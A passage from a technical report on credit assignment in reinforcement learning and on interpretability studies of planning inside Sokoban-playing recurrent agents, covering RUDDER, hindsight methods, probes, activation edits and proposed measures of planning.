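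Suppose a level's only reward is 10 for solving it, which happens at step 30. At step 5 the agent pushes a box left or right, each half of the time. After pushing left it solves the level in 80 percent of attempts, and after pushing right it never does. A perfect predictor of the final reward outputs 4 at the start and 8 after the agent pushes left. Suppose its prediction reaches 10 at step 20, after the last difficult push. RUDDER then gives rewards of 4 at the start, 4 at step 5, 2 at step 20 and 0 at step 30. If the agent pushes right instead, it gets 4 at the start and −4 at step 5, for a total of 0. The rewards for the two pushes now differ by 8 at step 5, so the learner no longer has to link the push to a reward 25 steps later.

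The equivalence does not hold when rewards are discounted. At γ = 0.97, the original reward is worth 4.0 from the start of the level, whereas the redistributed rewards are worth 8.5. At step 5, the difference in value between the two pushes rises from 3.7 to 8, which gives solving the level more weight relative to any reward whose timing has not changed. The agent also has less incentive to finish quickly, because after step 5 it has little left to lose by waiting. It could stand still and compute, and an experimenter might mistake this for an effect of better credit assignment.

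A Sokoban experimenter could avoid the problem by setting γ = 1 for both agents, as Arjona-Medina and colleagues did, but would then have to show again that the baseline agent plans. Alternatively, the experimenter could discount each reward when moving it to an earlier step. In the example, replacing the reward of 10 at step 30 with a reward of 10 × 0.97²⁵, or about 4.7, at step 5 leaves the discounted total from the start unchanged. The proof then works for discounted returns too.

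Redistributing rewards can also weaken the training signal from the value function, V. In the baseline, V has to predict how the level will turn out, which trains the shared recurrent layers to represent distant consequences. Under perfect redistribution, expected future rewards are zero, so V has almost nothing left to predict. If planning then declined, the loss of this training signal might be the cause. A reasonable precaution is to give both agents an additional output that predicts the original return, and to train it the same way in both.

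How much RUDDER would improve credit assignment in Sokoban is also uncertain. Its rewards resemble the errors δ, since both compare successive forecasts. The main difference is that RUDDER's predictor learns from the total rewards of finished episodes, while V learns partly from its own later estimates. RUDDER therefore helps only if its predictor evaluates positions more accurately than V does. To detect at step 5 that a level can no longer be solved, the predictor may itself have to look ahead, which would move the need for planning from the agent to the predictor.

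In one of the artificial tasks on which RUDDER was reported to learn quickly, an agent on a 31-by-31 grid can defuse a bomb and, half of the time, receive a reward of 1,000 at the end of the episode. Each step towards the bomb brings a small penalty and each step away a small reward, so short-sighted learning favors running away. RUDDER reached 90 percent of the maximum expected return sooner than all its rivals at every delay. Its lead over TD(λ)-style learning, which relies on λ-returns, grew exponentially with the delay. Its lead apparently also grew exponentially over Monte Carlo learning, which uses complete returns, and over Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible continuations before each move. The comparison with tree search is suggestive because it sets credit assignment against planning, but these were separate algorithms that stored their estimates in tables, and neither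 had a network in which planning could develop.

The gains were smaller when Arjona-Medina and colleagues added RUDDER to PPO in 52 Atari games. PPO with RUDDER learned faster on average in 32 games and more slowly in 20, and its final scores were higher in 29 and lower in 23. The improvement was clearest in four games they had chosen for their long delays. They warn that the predictor takes time to train, works poorly on very long episodes and can introduce misleading rewards. RUDDER also comes with its own exploration rule, which they gave to the PPO baseline as well. A Sokoban comparison would also need to use the same exploration rule for both agents.

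### Asking in hindsight which action mattered

Other methods leave the reward where it is and change how much each earlier action shares in it. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, train a model h to guess which action the agent took in state s, given a state that it reached later. If the later state makes an action seem more likely than the policy alone would, the action probably helped to bring that state about. They proved that

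$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k\ge1} \gamma^k\, \frac{h(a\mid s,S_k)}{\pi(a\mid s)}\, R_k\right]$$

where Q is the expected return after taking action a and r is the immediate reward. In the example level, the agent pushed left in every episode that ended in success, although its policy does so only half of the time. The ratio is therefore 2 for the left push and 0 for the right. For a detour that made no difference, it is 1 for every action, so the reward favors none of them. One episode can also update actions that the agent did not take.

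The method works badly when later states reveal too much about the actions that led to them. Meulemans and colleagues proved that if every sequence of actions leads to a different state, the method is equivalent to REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that credits each action with all the reward that follows. Sokoban comes fairly close to this condition. Different walks can end on the same square, but the board usually shows where the agent has pushed the boxes, so even an irrelevant push would seem necessary for reaching that exact board.

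Counterfactual contribution analysis (COCOA), which Meulemans and colleagues proposed as a remedy, replaces the later state with the rewarding outcome u. The share of the reward that an action receives is

$$w(s,a,u) = \frac{p(a\mid s,u)}{\pi(a\mid s)} - 1$$

For the final +10 in the example, w is 1 for the left push, −1 for the right push and 0 for irrelevant moves. In one test of COCOA, the agent must pick up a key at the first step to open a door to a treasure at the end, and it collects apples of varying value along the way. With 100 steps between key and door, COCOA learned to take the key in fewer episodes than the other methods. Longer distances hurt those methods much more than COCOA. The version of COCOA that identifies outcomes by reward size did noticeably worse when an apple was worth as much as the treasure. Sokoban gives the same +1 for each of four boxes, so an experiment there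 would need the version that learns features of the rewarding event.

Later work suggests that COCOA may not help much in Sokoban. In *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment*, Ramesh, He and colleagues (2026) found that random immediate rewards can dominate its updates even with a perfect hindsight model, and proposed R-HCA, a version that corrects this. They compared the methods in a game in which the agent moves a paddle to catch a falling fruit, but loses control of the paddle after a set number of steps. When control ended after four steps and the intervening rewards were very noisy, R-HCA did well and an ordinary agent with λ = 0.8 failed almost completely. With less noise, the ordinary agent was best at nearly every delay. Sokoban has delays but no random rewards, so the baseline may already be hard to beat. The hindsight methods in these tests also used no value function,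 which raises the same concern about the shared layers as RUDDER does.

Two further methods use memory to link distant events. Temporal value transport, as Arjona-Medina and colleagues describe it, uses attention over stored memories to turn later value estimates into artificial rewards for earlier steps, but does not guarantee that the best policy stays the same. Synthetic returns, as Ramesh and colleagues summarize them, predict how much a step will contribute to later rewards. A DRC has no separate memory of this kind. If an experimenter added one to the agent, the agent could use it to store plans as well as to assign credit, so the linking mechanism would have to be in a separate network that the agent cannot read when it acts.

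### Checking that credit assignment improved

The most direct manipulation check (a test of whether the treatment worked) compares the credit that training gives a push with the push's true effect. The true effect should come from actual replays. *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a 2026 paper on credit assignment for language models, warns that a model's guess at what would have happened otherwise depends on the model, unless someone calibrates it by restoring the earlier state and trying the alternative. This is easy in Sokoban because a program can restore any position exactly.

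The experimenter would freeze a partly trained agent, save the board and the recurrent state just before a push, and force the agent to make that push. The agent would then play the rest of the level, say, 200 times, sampling its moves from its policy as in training. The experimenter would repeat this from the same saved point with the alternative push and compare the average returns. With 200 attempts, a success rate of 80 percent has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a decisive push would be easy to detect. Restoring the recurrent state matters because it may already hold a plan. Both pushes should also be ones that the agent sometimes makes unprompted, since a push that contradicts its plan could fail for that reason alone.

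The next step is to compute the credit that each training method would give the same push in ordinary episodes. Meulemans and colleagues evaluated all their methods on the same episodes from a single shared policy, which prevents differences in skill from looking like differences in credit assignment. They scored each method by its signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \nabla V \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat\nabla V - \nabla V \rVert^2}$$

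Here ∇V is the true direction in which the weights should change to raise the expected return, and the hat marks the estimate from one episode. Meulemans and colleagues could calculate ∇V exactly because their environments were small. For full Sokoban levels, an average of the estimates from a very large number of episodes would have to replace the exact calculation.

The results should be broken down by delay. If a method improves credit only for rewards within ten steps, the experiment has not tested the hypothesis, whatever happens to planning. The sample should also include moves that make no difference, since a method could score well on decisive pushes by giving large credit to every move. A method could also fail to credit moves that do matter. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) compares the formal properties of these methods and finds that COCOA gives no credit to actions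 without a causal effect, but does not guarantee credit to every action that has one.

For RUDDER with γ = 1, the replays provide the right target directly, because Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved that a perfect redistribution leaves every action's advantage unchanged. If the two agents train on differently discounted rewards, their credits are on different scales, so the experimenter should compare how well each method ranks the pushes. The experimenter should also repeat the check during training, because the baseline may catch up as V improves. If the difference disappears before planning emerges, the treatment is weak.

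Replays could also serve as the treatment, with the measured effect of a push replacing the estimated advantage. This would leave the reward, the unroll and the network unchanged, and the only error would be sampling noise. But comparing two pushes once per episode would take about twenty times as many moves as the training itself. Each comparison takes 2,400 moves, with twenty attempts of 60 moves for each push. A training run of 250 million moves, at 120 moves per episode, has about 2.1 million episodes, so the replays would take about 5 billion moves.

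## What probes have shown inside Sokoban agents

Testing whether one agent plans less than another requires a way to find plans inside a network. Researchers have developed several methods for doing this in the DRC, and have partly worked out how one DRC network builds its plans.

### Inside a DRC

Guez and colleagues assembled the DRC from convolutions, which process each square of a grid together with its neighbors, and LSTM memory, which carries information forward in time. Its internal state has the same layout as the board, so every square of the puzzle has its own activations in every layer. A DRC(3,3) with 32 channels, meaning 32 numbers per square, chooses a move as follows:

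1. An encoder converts the board into a grid e, with 32 numbers for each square.
2. The first layer updates its activations, using e, its own previous output and the top layer's previous output.
3. The second and third layers update in turn, using e, their own previous output and the new output of the layer below. This completes one tick.
4. The network runs two more ticks with the same weights and the same e.
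5. A final block, which no longer has the layout of the board, converts the top layer's output into a probability for each move and an estimate of the expected return.

If F stands for one tick and s for the activations that the network carries forward, the recurrent part of a move is

$$s_t = F(F(F(s_{t-1}, e_t), e_t), e_t)$$

Each layer has a memory c, called the cell state, and an output h. In the version that Taufeeque and colleagues analyzed, a tick updates them like this:

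$$c' = f \odot c + i \odot j, \qquad h' = o \odot \tanh(c')$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two arrays entry by entry. The gate f sets how much of the old memory the layer keeps, i and j together determine what it adds, and o controls what it passes on. The network computes all four from the three-by-three patch around each square. The layer's output can be negative, which matters later for how the agent abandons a bad route.

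Because the patches are so small, a convolution moves information only one square at a time. With nine layer updates per move, a route can grow by roughly nine squares from either end before the agent has to act. A shortcut called pool-and-inject also gives each layer each channel's average and maximum over the whole board, but these summaries discard location.

### Extra computation before the first move

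Guez and colleagues judged planning by its effects on behavior, such as whether an agent does better with more time to think. They forced trained networks to stay put for up to ten steps at the start of each episode, so the networks kept computing while the board stayed the same. They tested five networks on the same 5,000 medium-difficulty levels, from a set containing only levels that a weaker agent had failed ten times. The extra steps raised the share of levels solved by about 5%. A network with ordinary LSTM layers, which have no grid layout, showed no such gain.

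Taufeeque and colleagues found nearly the same effect in a DRC(3,3) that they trained themselves, where six extra steps raised the success rate by 4.7%. They also found that in levels the agent solved only with the extra steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early without them, which likely explains the effect.

A gain of this kind does not prove that the network plans, because heuristics that take several ticks to settle would also benefit from more ticks. To rule out that explanation, researchers had to find the plan itself inside the network.

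### Reading future moves from single squares

Bush and colleagues looked in their agent's activations for two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next enter it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each fact has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never.

The agent can solve the small level from the start of this report by going down, left, left, up, right and right. Before the first move, the correct box value is "right" for the square where the box starts and the next square along, because the agent will push the box off both. It is "never" for the other six squares. The agent value for the box's starting square is "left", because the agent will enter it from the left. Nobody can fill in these values until the episode is over, so a probe that predicts them correctly at the start has decoded the agent's future behavior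 from its activations.

For each value k, the probe multiplies the 32 cell-state activations at a square by 32 weights, w_k, and adds up the results. It then predicts the value with the highest total. Five values with 32 weights each make 160 parameters, far too few for the probe to solve Sokoban levels itself. Bush and colleagues trained such probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes from other levels. A baseline probe took as input only the contents of the same square on the board.

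Most squares have the value "never", so a probe could be right most of the time by always predicting it. Bush and colleagues therefore reported F1 scores, which combine how often the probe is correct when it predicts a given value with the share of squares with that value that it finds. A perfect score is 1. The table gives their scores for each value, for the three layers (L1 to L3) and the baseline.

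| Value | Agent, L1 | Agent, L2 | Agent, L3 | Agent, board only | Box, L1 | Box, L2 | Box, L3 | Box, board only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Up | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Down | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Left | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Right | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.31 |

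The baseline is weak because the contents of one square give no information about the walls and boxes around it. When Bush and colleagues also trained probes on three-by-three patches, the baseline's scores for the four directions rose to between 0.33 and 0.42, while those of the layer 3 probes reached about 0.87 for the agent and 0.92 to 0.93 for boxes. Sokoban has no randomness and the trained agent always takes its most probable move, so the starting board determines the entire episode, and a large enough classifier that saw the whole board could in principle predict everything. The comparison therefore shows that the network has already computed much of the agent's future behavior and stored it in a form that a simple probe can read, but not that the network uses this information.

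The probes recover a map of arrows that does not fully specify the order of the moves. Bush and colleagues checked whether the agent also stores a list of actions, with entries such as "left in three steps' time". They used probes with 10,240 parameters to predict the action one to ten steps ahead from a whole layer. These probes did only a little better than a baseline given the whole board, so the agent does not seem to store its plan as a list.

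As the agent waited for five thinking steps (15 ticks), the probe's map became a steadily better prediction of what the agent went on to do. In one level, the map first showed a box going down a corridor to a target, which would have blocked the corridor and cut the agent off from another box and its target. Over the next few ticks, a longer route that avoided the corridor replaced the first one.

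Bush and colleagues also tested the agent on levels unlike any in training. When they removed the agent from the board, the network still formed routes from boxes to targets, although in some of these levels the plan later disappeared. When they added a wall across a planned route after the episode had begun, the network formed a different route. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the network used the shortcut in some levels but not in others. The researchers suggest that the network may treat some routes as finished and stop improving them.

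### Changing the plan changes the behavior

To test whether the agent acts on the map, Bush and colleagues edited it. They added the probe's weights for value k to the activations g at a chosen square (x, y):

$$g'_{x,y} \leftarrow g_{x,y} + w_k$$

This makes the probe predict value k for the square. If the agent acts on the same information, its behavior should change to match.

Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push one box to its target by a short or a long route. Without the edit, the agent took the short route. The edit marked the squares of the short route "never" at every step. It also marked the first square of the long route with the appropriate direction until the agent had entered that square or pushed the box off it. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the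 level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the edits with random vectors of similar size.

| Edited layer | Agent's path, probe weights | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits often worked too, and their results varied widely. For the agent's path at layer 3, the standard deviation across five sets of random vectors was 38 percentage points. Merely disturbing the activations on the short path can evidently drive the agent off it. The clearest result is therefore for boxes at layer 3, where random edits almost never worked.

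The agent might also have been avoiding the squares marked "never" without forming a new plan. When Bush and colleagues left those marks out, success fell, much more for the agent's path than for the box's route. But in the examples they show, the rest of the long way appeared in the map after they edited only its first square, as one would expect if the network had built a new plan around the edit.

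A third set of 200 levels links the map to thinking time. In each level, one box is next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. Without thinking steps, the agent did this and solved none of the levels, but with a few it solved the vast majority.

Bush and colleagues then withheld the thinking steps and wrote in part of the plan the agent would have formed during them. One edit marked the target at the mouth of the corridor as a square the agent would step onto on its way in. Another marked the first box to be pushed out of the way. Either edit let the agent solve levels it otherwise failed. A general disturbance is very unlikely to explain this, because the agent had to do better than its default and the two edits worked best in different layers.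 At layer 2, the path edit was highly successful, but the box edit did no better than random vectors. At layer 3, the box edit was much more successful than the path edit. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between its plans at layer 2 or just after it.

### Harder levels and a second agent

All of these edits took place in levels that Bush and colleagues had designed by hand. Taufeeque and colleagues objected that most such levels do not require long-term planning, and tested their own agent on the hard levels of the standard set. Guez and colleagues had built the hard set from levels that a good DRC(3,3) failed ten times.

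The probes took in the activations of all three layers at a square. The box probe had an F1 score of 0.86, and the agent probe scored 0.72. The box probe also predicted box moves 50 steps in advance with over 90% accuracy. These figures exclude the first five steps of each episode, when the plan is still forming, so they describe a mature plan.

They also used a more careful edit. Where Bush and colleagues added the same vector every time, Taufeeque and colleagues made the smallest change that would raise the probe's output for the chosen direction to a set level α. For activations h and probe weights p, that change is

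$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h \cdot p)$$

Taufeeque and colleagues also set the outputs for the other directions to zero. On average, the box moved in the new direction in 49.3% of cases. In many of the failures, the requested push would have got the box stuck, for example against a wall that it would later have to leave. They therefore also calculated a best-case figure of 82.5%, which counts a success if at least one of the three alternative directions works without such a mistake.

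The failures may have occurred because the agent rejected bad plans, or they may be a by-product of the method, as Taufeeque and colleagues point out. They edited the activations at only one square, so the activations elsewhere still encoded the old route, and the contradiction may have disrupted the network. When they stopped editing, the agent usually worked out a better plan and followed it, which suggests that it keeps revising the map as it plays.

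Edits to the agent's own path worked much less well, at 7.1% on average and 20.7% in the best case. The 98.8% that Bush and colleagues reported came from a different test, using hand-made levels in which the agent had a long walk before it reached any box. On ordinary levels, the agent spends much of its time pushing, and its path then follows from the plan for the box. Taufeeque and colleagues later found support for this explanation in the same network, where the activations for the agent's path affect its moves only when it is not pushing a box.

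### Path channels and the kernels that extend them

In that later work, Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels of the network, 32 in each of three layers, instead of using probes. They found that many channels hold part of the plan directly. If a "box right" channel is strongly active at a square, a box on that square will go right. They call these path channels and counted 59: 20 for box moves, 10 for agent moves and 29 that combine several directions. Of the other 37, some mark targets or pass the next move to the output, and 21 had no clear meaning.

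Some path channels are short-term, covering roughly the next ten steps, and others are long-term, covering ten to fifty steps ahead. The network needs both because two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel stores the second crossing until the first is over, and the second then moves to a short-term channel.

Editing path channels redirected the agent more often than editing through probes. For box moves, it succeeded in 86.3% of cases, against 82.5% for the probe, and for agent moves in 53.2%, against 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the difference to the probe also giving weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. Anyone who uses probes to compare agents will have to account for these correlated channels.

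Next, they tested how much the agent depends on these channels. At each step they erased what a group of channels had carried over from earlier steps, then let the network recompute those channels from the current board. This removes the memory of a plan but leaves whatever the network can work out on the spot. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6%, whereas erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. To compare groups of equal size, they also erased random sets of 37 path channels, which reduced the solve rate by 41.3%. The path channels therefore matter more, although the others contribute something.

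The weights that connect the channels reveal how the network constructs a route. These weights come in small grids called kernels, each of which determines how activity at one square affects the squares around it. Taufeeque and colleagues describe five operations:

1. **Starting a route.** Kernels in the encoder activate path channels beside the boxes, the agent and the targets.
2. **Extending it.** Plan extension kernels copy the activity to the next square in the same direction, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Weaker kernels pass it to a channel for a different direction, so a route usually turns only when it cannot go straight on.
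3. **Stopping it.** Walls, boxes and targets add negative activity, which keeps the route from running through them.
4. **Pruning it.** If a route ends at an obstacle, the extension kernels carry the negative activity back along it and erase its last few squares. Another route can then take over.
5. **Choosing between routes.** Where short-term channels for different directions are active at the same square, each suppresses the others, and the strongest wins.

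Taufeeque and colleagues tested several of these operations by interfering with them. In one large level, a route growing backwards from the target ran into a wall, and the network withdrew it and found the way through. When they made the negative activity at the wall positive, the network kept the bad route and tried to connect it through the wall. They repeated this edit at points in 512 levels where part of a plan had suddenly faded next to a square with negative activity. The edit prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels but only 48.9% in short-term channels, where negative activity also has other uses. In a level with two equally good routes, cutting the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels left both routes active instead of one.

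A further test used this account of how the network plans to fix a failure. On boards much larger than those in training, activity faded before a route was complete, and the network failed zig-zag levels larger than 15 by 15. Multiplying the kernels that update and maintain the plan by 1.2 let the network solve zig-zag levels up to 25 by 25. Larger factors could make the activity chaotic.

Taufeeque and colleagues still do not know what makes the network switch from one box to another when it does, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan.

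Most of this work concerns a single network, but it also covers four more DRC(3,3) networks trained from other seeds. An automatic procedure labeled each channel that predicted moves in one direction accurately enough. It found 28 to 38 channels for box and agent moves in each of the five networks, including both short-term and long-term ones. The extension kernels looked similar in all five, and most showed the pattern of mutual suppression clearly. The figures for erasing channels come only from the original network. The results suggest that chance differences between runs do not remove the mechanism, but because all five networks shared a training method, they don't show whether a different method of credit assignment would remove it.

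### Whether the agent searches

Bush and colleagues concluded that their agent performs a parallel form of bidirectional search. In their visualizations, several routes grow at once, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, until they meet. They supported this conclusion with corridor levels like those described above, in which the agent is prone to make a fatal push on a box at the entrance. When the corridor was two squares long, the agent solved at least half of the levels without any thinking steps. To do the same, it needed two steps when the corridor was ten squares long and three when it was fourteen. This pattern is expected if a route has to grow back from the far end before it can affect the first push.

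In their earlier study, Taufeeque and colleagues looked in two ways for search in their stricter sense, in which the agent compares the values of rival plans. First, they trained probes to read the network's estimate of its return. Probes with access to the whole board recovered nearly all of the variation in this estimate. Probes limited to one square recovered between 41% and 79%, depending on the layer, and their outputs showed no sign of separate values for separate plans. Taufeeque and colleagues think the successful probes were probably just counting the squares the agent would step on.

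Second, they compared the number of thinking steps a level required with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examined to solve it, and found almost no relationship. This is weak evidence against search in general, because the levels that take A* the most work need not be the same ones that take the most work for a method that extends many routes at once from both ends. The failure to find plan values is more informative, but the values could exist in a form that linear probes miss, and Taufeeque and colleagues had only low confidence in their conclusion against explicit search.

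The circuit analysis by Taufeeque and colleagues strengthens the case for search. They found kernels that extend routes in both directions, a pattern Bush and colleagues had seen in a different network. They also found two rival routes active at the same time and a mechanism that picks one, which the earlier study had looked for but not found. Pruning is a kind of evaluation, since it removes routes that run into obstacles, and the extension kernels work as a partial model of how boxes move. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the strength of a path channel to an estimate of an action's value, and describe the network as a mesa-optimizer, as Hubinger and colleagues define the term.

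The same analysis provides the best evidence against search in the strict sense. If the network compared expected returns, it would choose shorter routes, because each step in training carried a penalty of 0.1. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this in a level with two routes from a box to a target, one 13 squares long and the other 7. They wrote both routes into the activations, leaving each two squares short of completion, and the network chose the longer one. When they left the longer route three squares short and the shorter route two, it chose the shorter one. The choice depended on which route reached its goal sooner and with stronger activity. In ordinary play the network usually chooses the shorter route, but only because that route takes fewer ticks to complete.

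The selection is also local, because channels compete at single squares and the network doesn't need to compare two complete plans. A bias built into the kernels breaks ties. This may help explain a failure recorded in the earlier study, where the agent tried indefinitely to put two boxes on the same target. Bush and colleagues saw their agent resolve such conflicts in several levels, so it can do this, but not reliably.

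Much of the remaining disagreement about whether the network searches is over the word "value". The network generates rival partial routes, discards those that run into obstacles and keeps the strongest. This is search if a route's strength counts as its value, but the experiment with the two routes suggests that it is not search if a value must predict how much reward a plan will earn.

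## Measuring how much an agent plans

A researcher can sometimes show that an agent plans with a single kind of evidence, such as redirecting the agent by editing its plan, but showing that one agent plans less than another requires a number that means the same thing for both. Planning has no natural unit, and agents can differ in how long their plans are, how much computation they use for planning, and how many of their moves depend on their plans. Stronger credit assignment could change any of these without changing the others.

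### Probe accuracy

The simplest candidate measure is the F1 score of a probe for box or agent moves, averaged over the five possible values. Bush and colleagues tracked this score in one agent during training, saving a copy every million steps for the first 50 million. Most of the increase came early, and the 50-million-step copy still scored somewhat lower than the finished agent.

Bush and colleagues trained new probes for every copy of the agent. Anyone comparing two agents would have to do the same, because the labels depend on what each agent goes on to do, and even agents that behave identically may store their routes in different channels. The amount of data should also be the same for both agents. Bush and colleagues used 3,000 training episodes for the finished agent but only 1,000 for each earlier copy.

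However, separate probes with separate labels give each agent a different test. Suppose one agent always takes the left-hand of two equally good routes, while another chooses according to where the distant boxes are. The first agent's moves are easier to predict, so its probe scores higher, even though the agent may be planning less. This is a serious problem because, under the substitution argument, stronger credit assignment should give an agent more fixed habits.

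Subtracting the score of a probe trained only on the board removes some of this advantage. But a probe limited to a few squares cannot detect habits that depend on the whole board. A better baseline would use a network of the same design with random weights. The experimenter would give it the same boards and train a probe on its activations to predict the real agent's behavior.

A low score is also ambiguous, because the experimenter may have probed for the wrong concept. Someone who had only looked for a list of upcoming actions in Bush and colleagues' agent would have found little sign of a plan. Single-square probes also scored moderately lower when predicting the direction in which the agent would leave a square than when predicting the direction from which it would enter. If stronger credit assignment led an agent to store its path by exit direction, the standard probe's score would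 fall even if the agent planned as much as before.

A high probe score may reflect information that the network does not use. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied language models completing rhyming couplets. In the largest models, probes at the end of the first line accurately predicted the rhyme that the model would later write. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations there with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the completions switched to the new rhyme. In every other model they tested, including one with 70 billion parameters, almost none did. Those models relied on the rhyme word itself, and the information at the end of the line may have been a by-product of attending to that word. Similarly, in Sokoban, Taufeeque and colleagues could read the agent's path quite well but rarely change it.

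### Plan improvement over ticks

A second measure is the rise in probe accuracy while the agent waits. For a DRC(3,3) given five thinking steps, it is

$$\Delta F_1 = F_1(\text{tick }15) - F_1(\text{tick }1)$$

Measuring how much a plan improves during computation comes closer to measuring planning than a single score does. Bush and colleagues found that the agent's ability to improve its plan in this way appeared early in training. Copies of the agent whose plans improved more also tended to solve more additional levels when given thinking steps. But these copies all came from one training run, in which many abilities developed together, so the correlation does not show that the measure would correctly rank separately trained agents.

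A low value can mean fast planning, because an agent whose map is already good after one tick has little room to improve. A high value can also be misleading, because F1 measures agreement with what the agent later does, which may not be a good solution. If an agent wavers between two equally good routes and then settles on one, its score rises even though the plan is no better.

A remedy is to judge the decoded plan without reference to the agent's later behavior. Taufeeque and colleagues measured the chains of arrows that start at boxes and found that they grew longer during thinking steps. An experimenter could also use the rules of the game to check whether the decoded routes would bring every box to a target.

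The measure also misses planning within a single pass through the network. A ResNet sends the board through a stack of layers once per move and keeps no memory between moves. In Bush and colleagues' ResNet, which had 24 blocks of layers, probes for box routes improved up to about the tenth block and probes for the agent's path up to about the sixteenth, so the network seems to build its plan layer by layer. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a different ResNet whose box probe reached an F1 score of 0.845, close to that of their DRC(3,3), but extra steps did not improve its plan because it starts afresh at every move. Two DRCs of the same size would differ less than a DRC and a ResNet do, but training could still lead one to do more of its planning in the first tick.

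### Thinking-time gain

The thinking-time gain is the difference between the share of levels an agent solves with extra steps and the share it solves without them, so measuring it requires no probe. Two other agents trained by Bush and colleagues show that the gain does not track planning in a simple way. The DRC(1,9) has one layer and runs it nine times per move, while the DRC(9,1) has nine layers and runs each once, so both make nine layer updates per move. Both trained for 100 million steps.

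| Agent | Unseen levels solved | Extra ticks in five thinking steps | Gain on medium levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(1,9) | 84.9% | 45 | 0.8 points |
| DRC(9,1) | 94.2% | 5 | 5.3 points |

A small gain from extra ticks does not show that an agent plans little. The DRC(1,9) gained much less than the other agent from nine times as many extra ticks, yet probes could read routes from both agents, and editing those routes could redirect both. The DRC(1,9) may have gained little partly because it already computed enough before each move. But its map did become more accurate during the extra ticks, so its planning was not finished when they began. Perhaps its single layer could improve a route but not find the different one that a hard level needed.

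The gain is also easy to measure badly. Let b be the number of levels that the agent solves only with thinking steps, c the number it solves only without them, and n the number tested. The net gain and its approximate standard error are

$$G = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{SE}(G) \approx \frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

If an agent gained 44 levels out of 1,000 and lost 36, its net gain would be 0.8 percentage points with a standard error of 0.9, which is indistinguishable from zero. Counting only the gained levels, b, would be worse, because that count can never be negative and an agent whose moves merely change at random when it waits would still score on it. Bush and colleagues describe the measure they use during training as this kind of count: the number of levels that the agent fails by default and solves with thinking steps.

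Extra thinking steps can also reduce performance. Taufeeque and colleagues found that success fell slightly when their agent took more than 16 thinking steps, and that it could solve one large level with up to 16 steps but not with 32 or more. An experimenter should therefore measure net gain at several numbers of steps, on levels that leave both agents room to improve.

### Search depth in the corridor levels

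The corridor levels test whether planning takes longer when the second box is farther away. In these levels, greedily pushing the first box onto its target cuts the agent off from the second box, at the far end of the corridor. Bush and colleagues recorded how many thinking steps their DRC(3,3) needed to solve at least half of the levels with each corridor length.

| Corridor length in squares | Thinking steps needed |
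|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 14 | 3 |

Their description of the levels gives the second length as 6, but their sentence reporting the result gives it as 4. The second figure is probably a slip, since they list 2, 6, 10 and 14 as the lengths they built. With those lengths, the four points lie exactly on a line:

$$s_{1/2} = \frac{L-2}{4}$$

Here L is the corridor length and s₁/₂ is the number of thinking steps needed to solve half of the levels. Each additional step (three ticks) covers four more squares. If the second length really was 4, the best-fitting line has almost the same slope, one step per 4.3 squares.

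These thresholds are rounded to whole steps, and the first one cannot fall below zero, so they discard information. It would be better to fit all the individual attempts at once. If p is the probability of solving a level with s thinking steps, a suitable model is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s - \beta_2 L$$

The ratio β₂/β₁ is then the number of extra thinking steps that each extra square requires. The experimenter would fit the model separately to each agent and compare the ratios. If a second agent needed 0, 0, 1 and 1 steps at the four lengths, a straight line fitted to its thresholds would have a slope of 0.1 steps per square, compared with 0.25 for the first agent.

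The experimenter could estimate the uncertainty in that difference by repeatedly resampling levels at random with replacement and refitting the model. Bush and colleagues made their 80 levels of each length by rotating and reflecting a small number of hand-drawn layouts, so levels from the same layout are not independent. Each draw should therefore take a layout together with all its copies, and a serious comparison would need many more layouts.

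A shallower slope could mean that the second agent extends its routes faster, not that it plans less. It could also mean that the agent has learned never to push a box into the mouth of a corridor, a rule that would solve the levels immediately at every length. An agent might well learn this rule under stronger credit assignment. An agent that always makes the greedy push would fail at every length, however long it waited. The ratio has little meaning for an agent that uses either of these strategies, because thinking steps hardly affect its success.

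A matched set of levels could distinguish an agent that plans quickly from one that follows a simple rule about corridor mouths. In these levels, the box at the far end would already be on its target, so blocking the corridor would do no harm and the greedy push would be the quickest way to finish. The planning agent should make the push in these levels and avoid it in the originals, while the rule-following agent should avoid it in both.

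### Causal reliance on the plan

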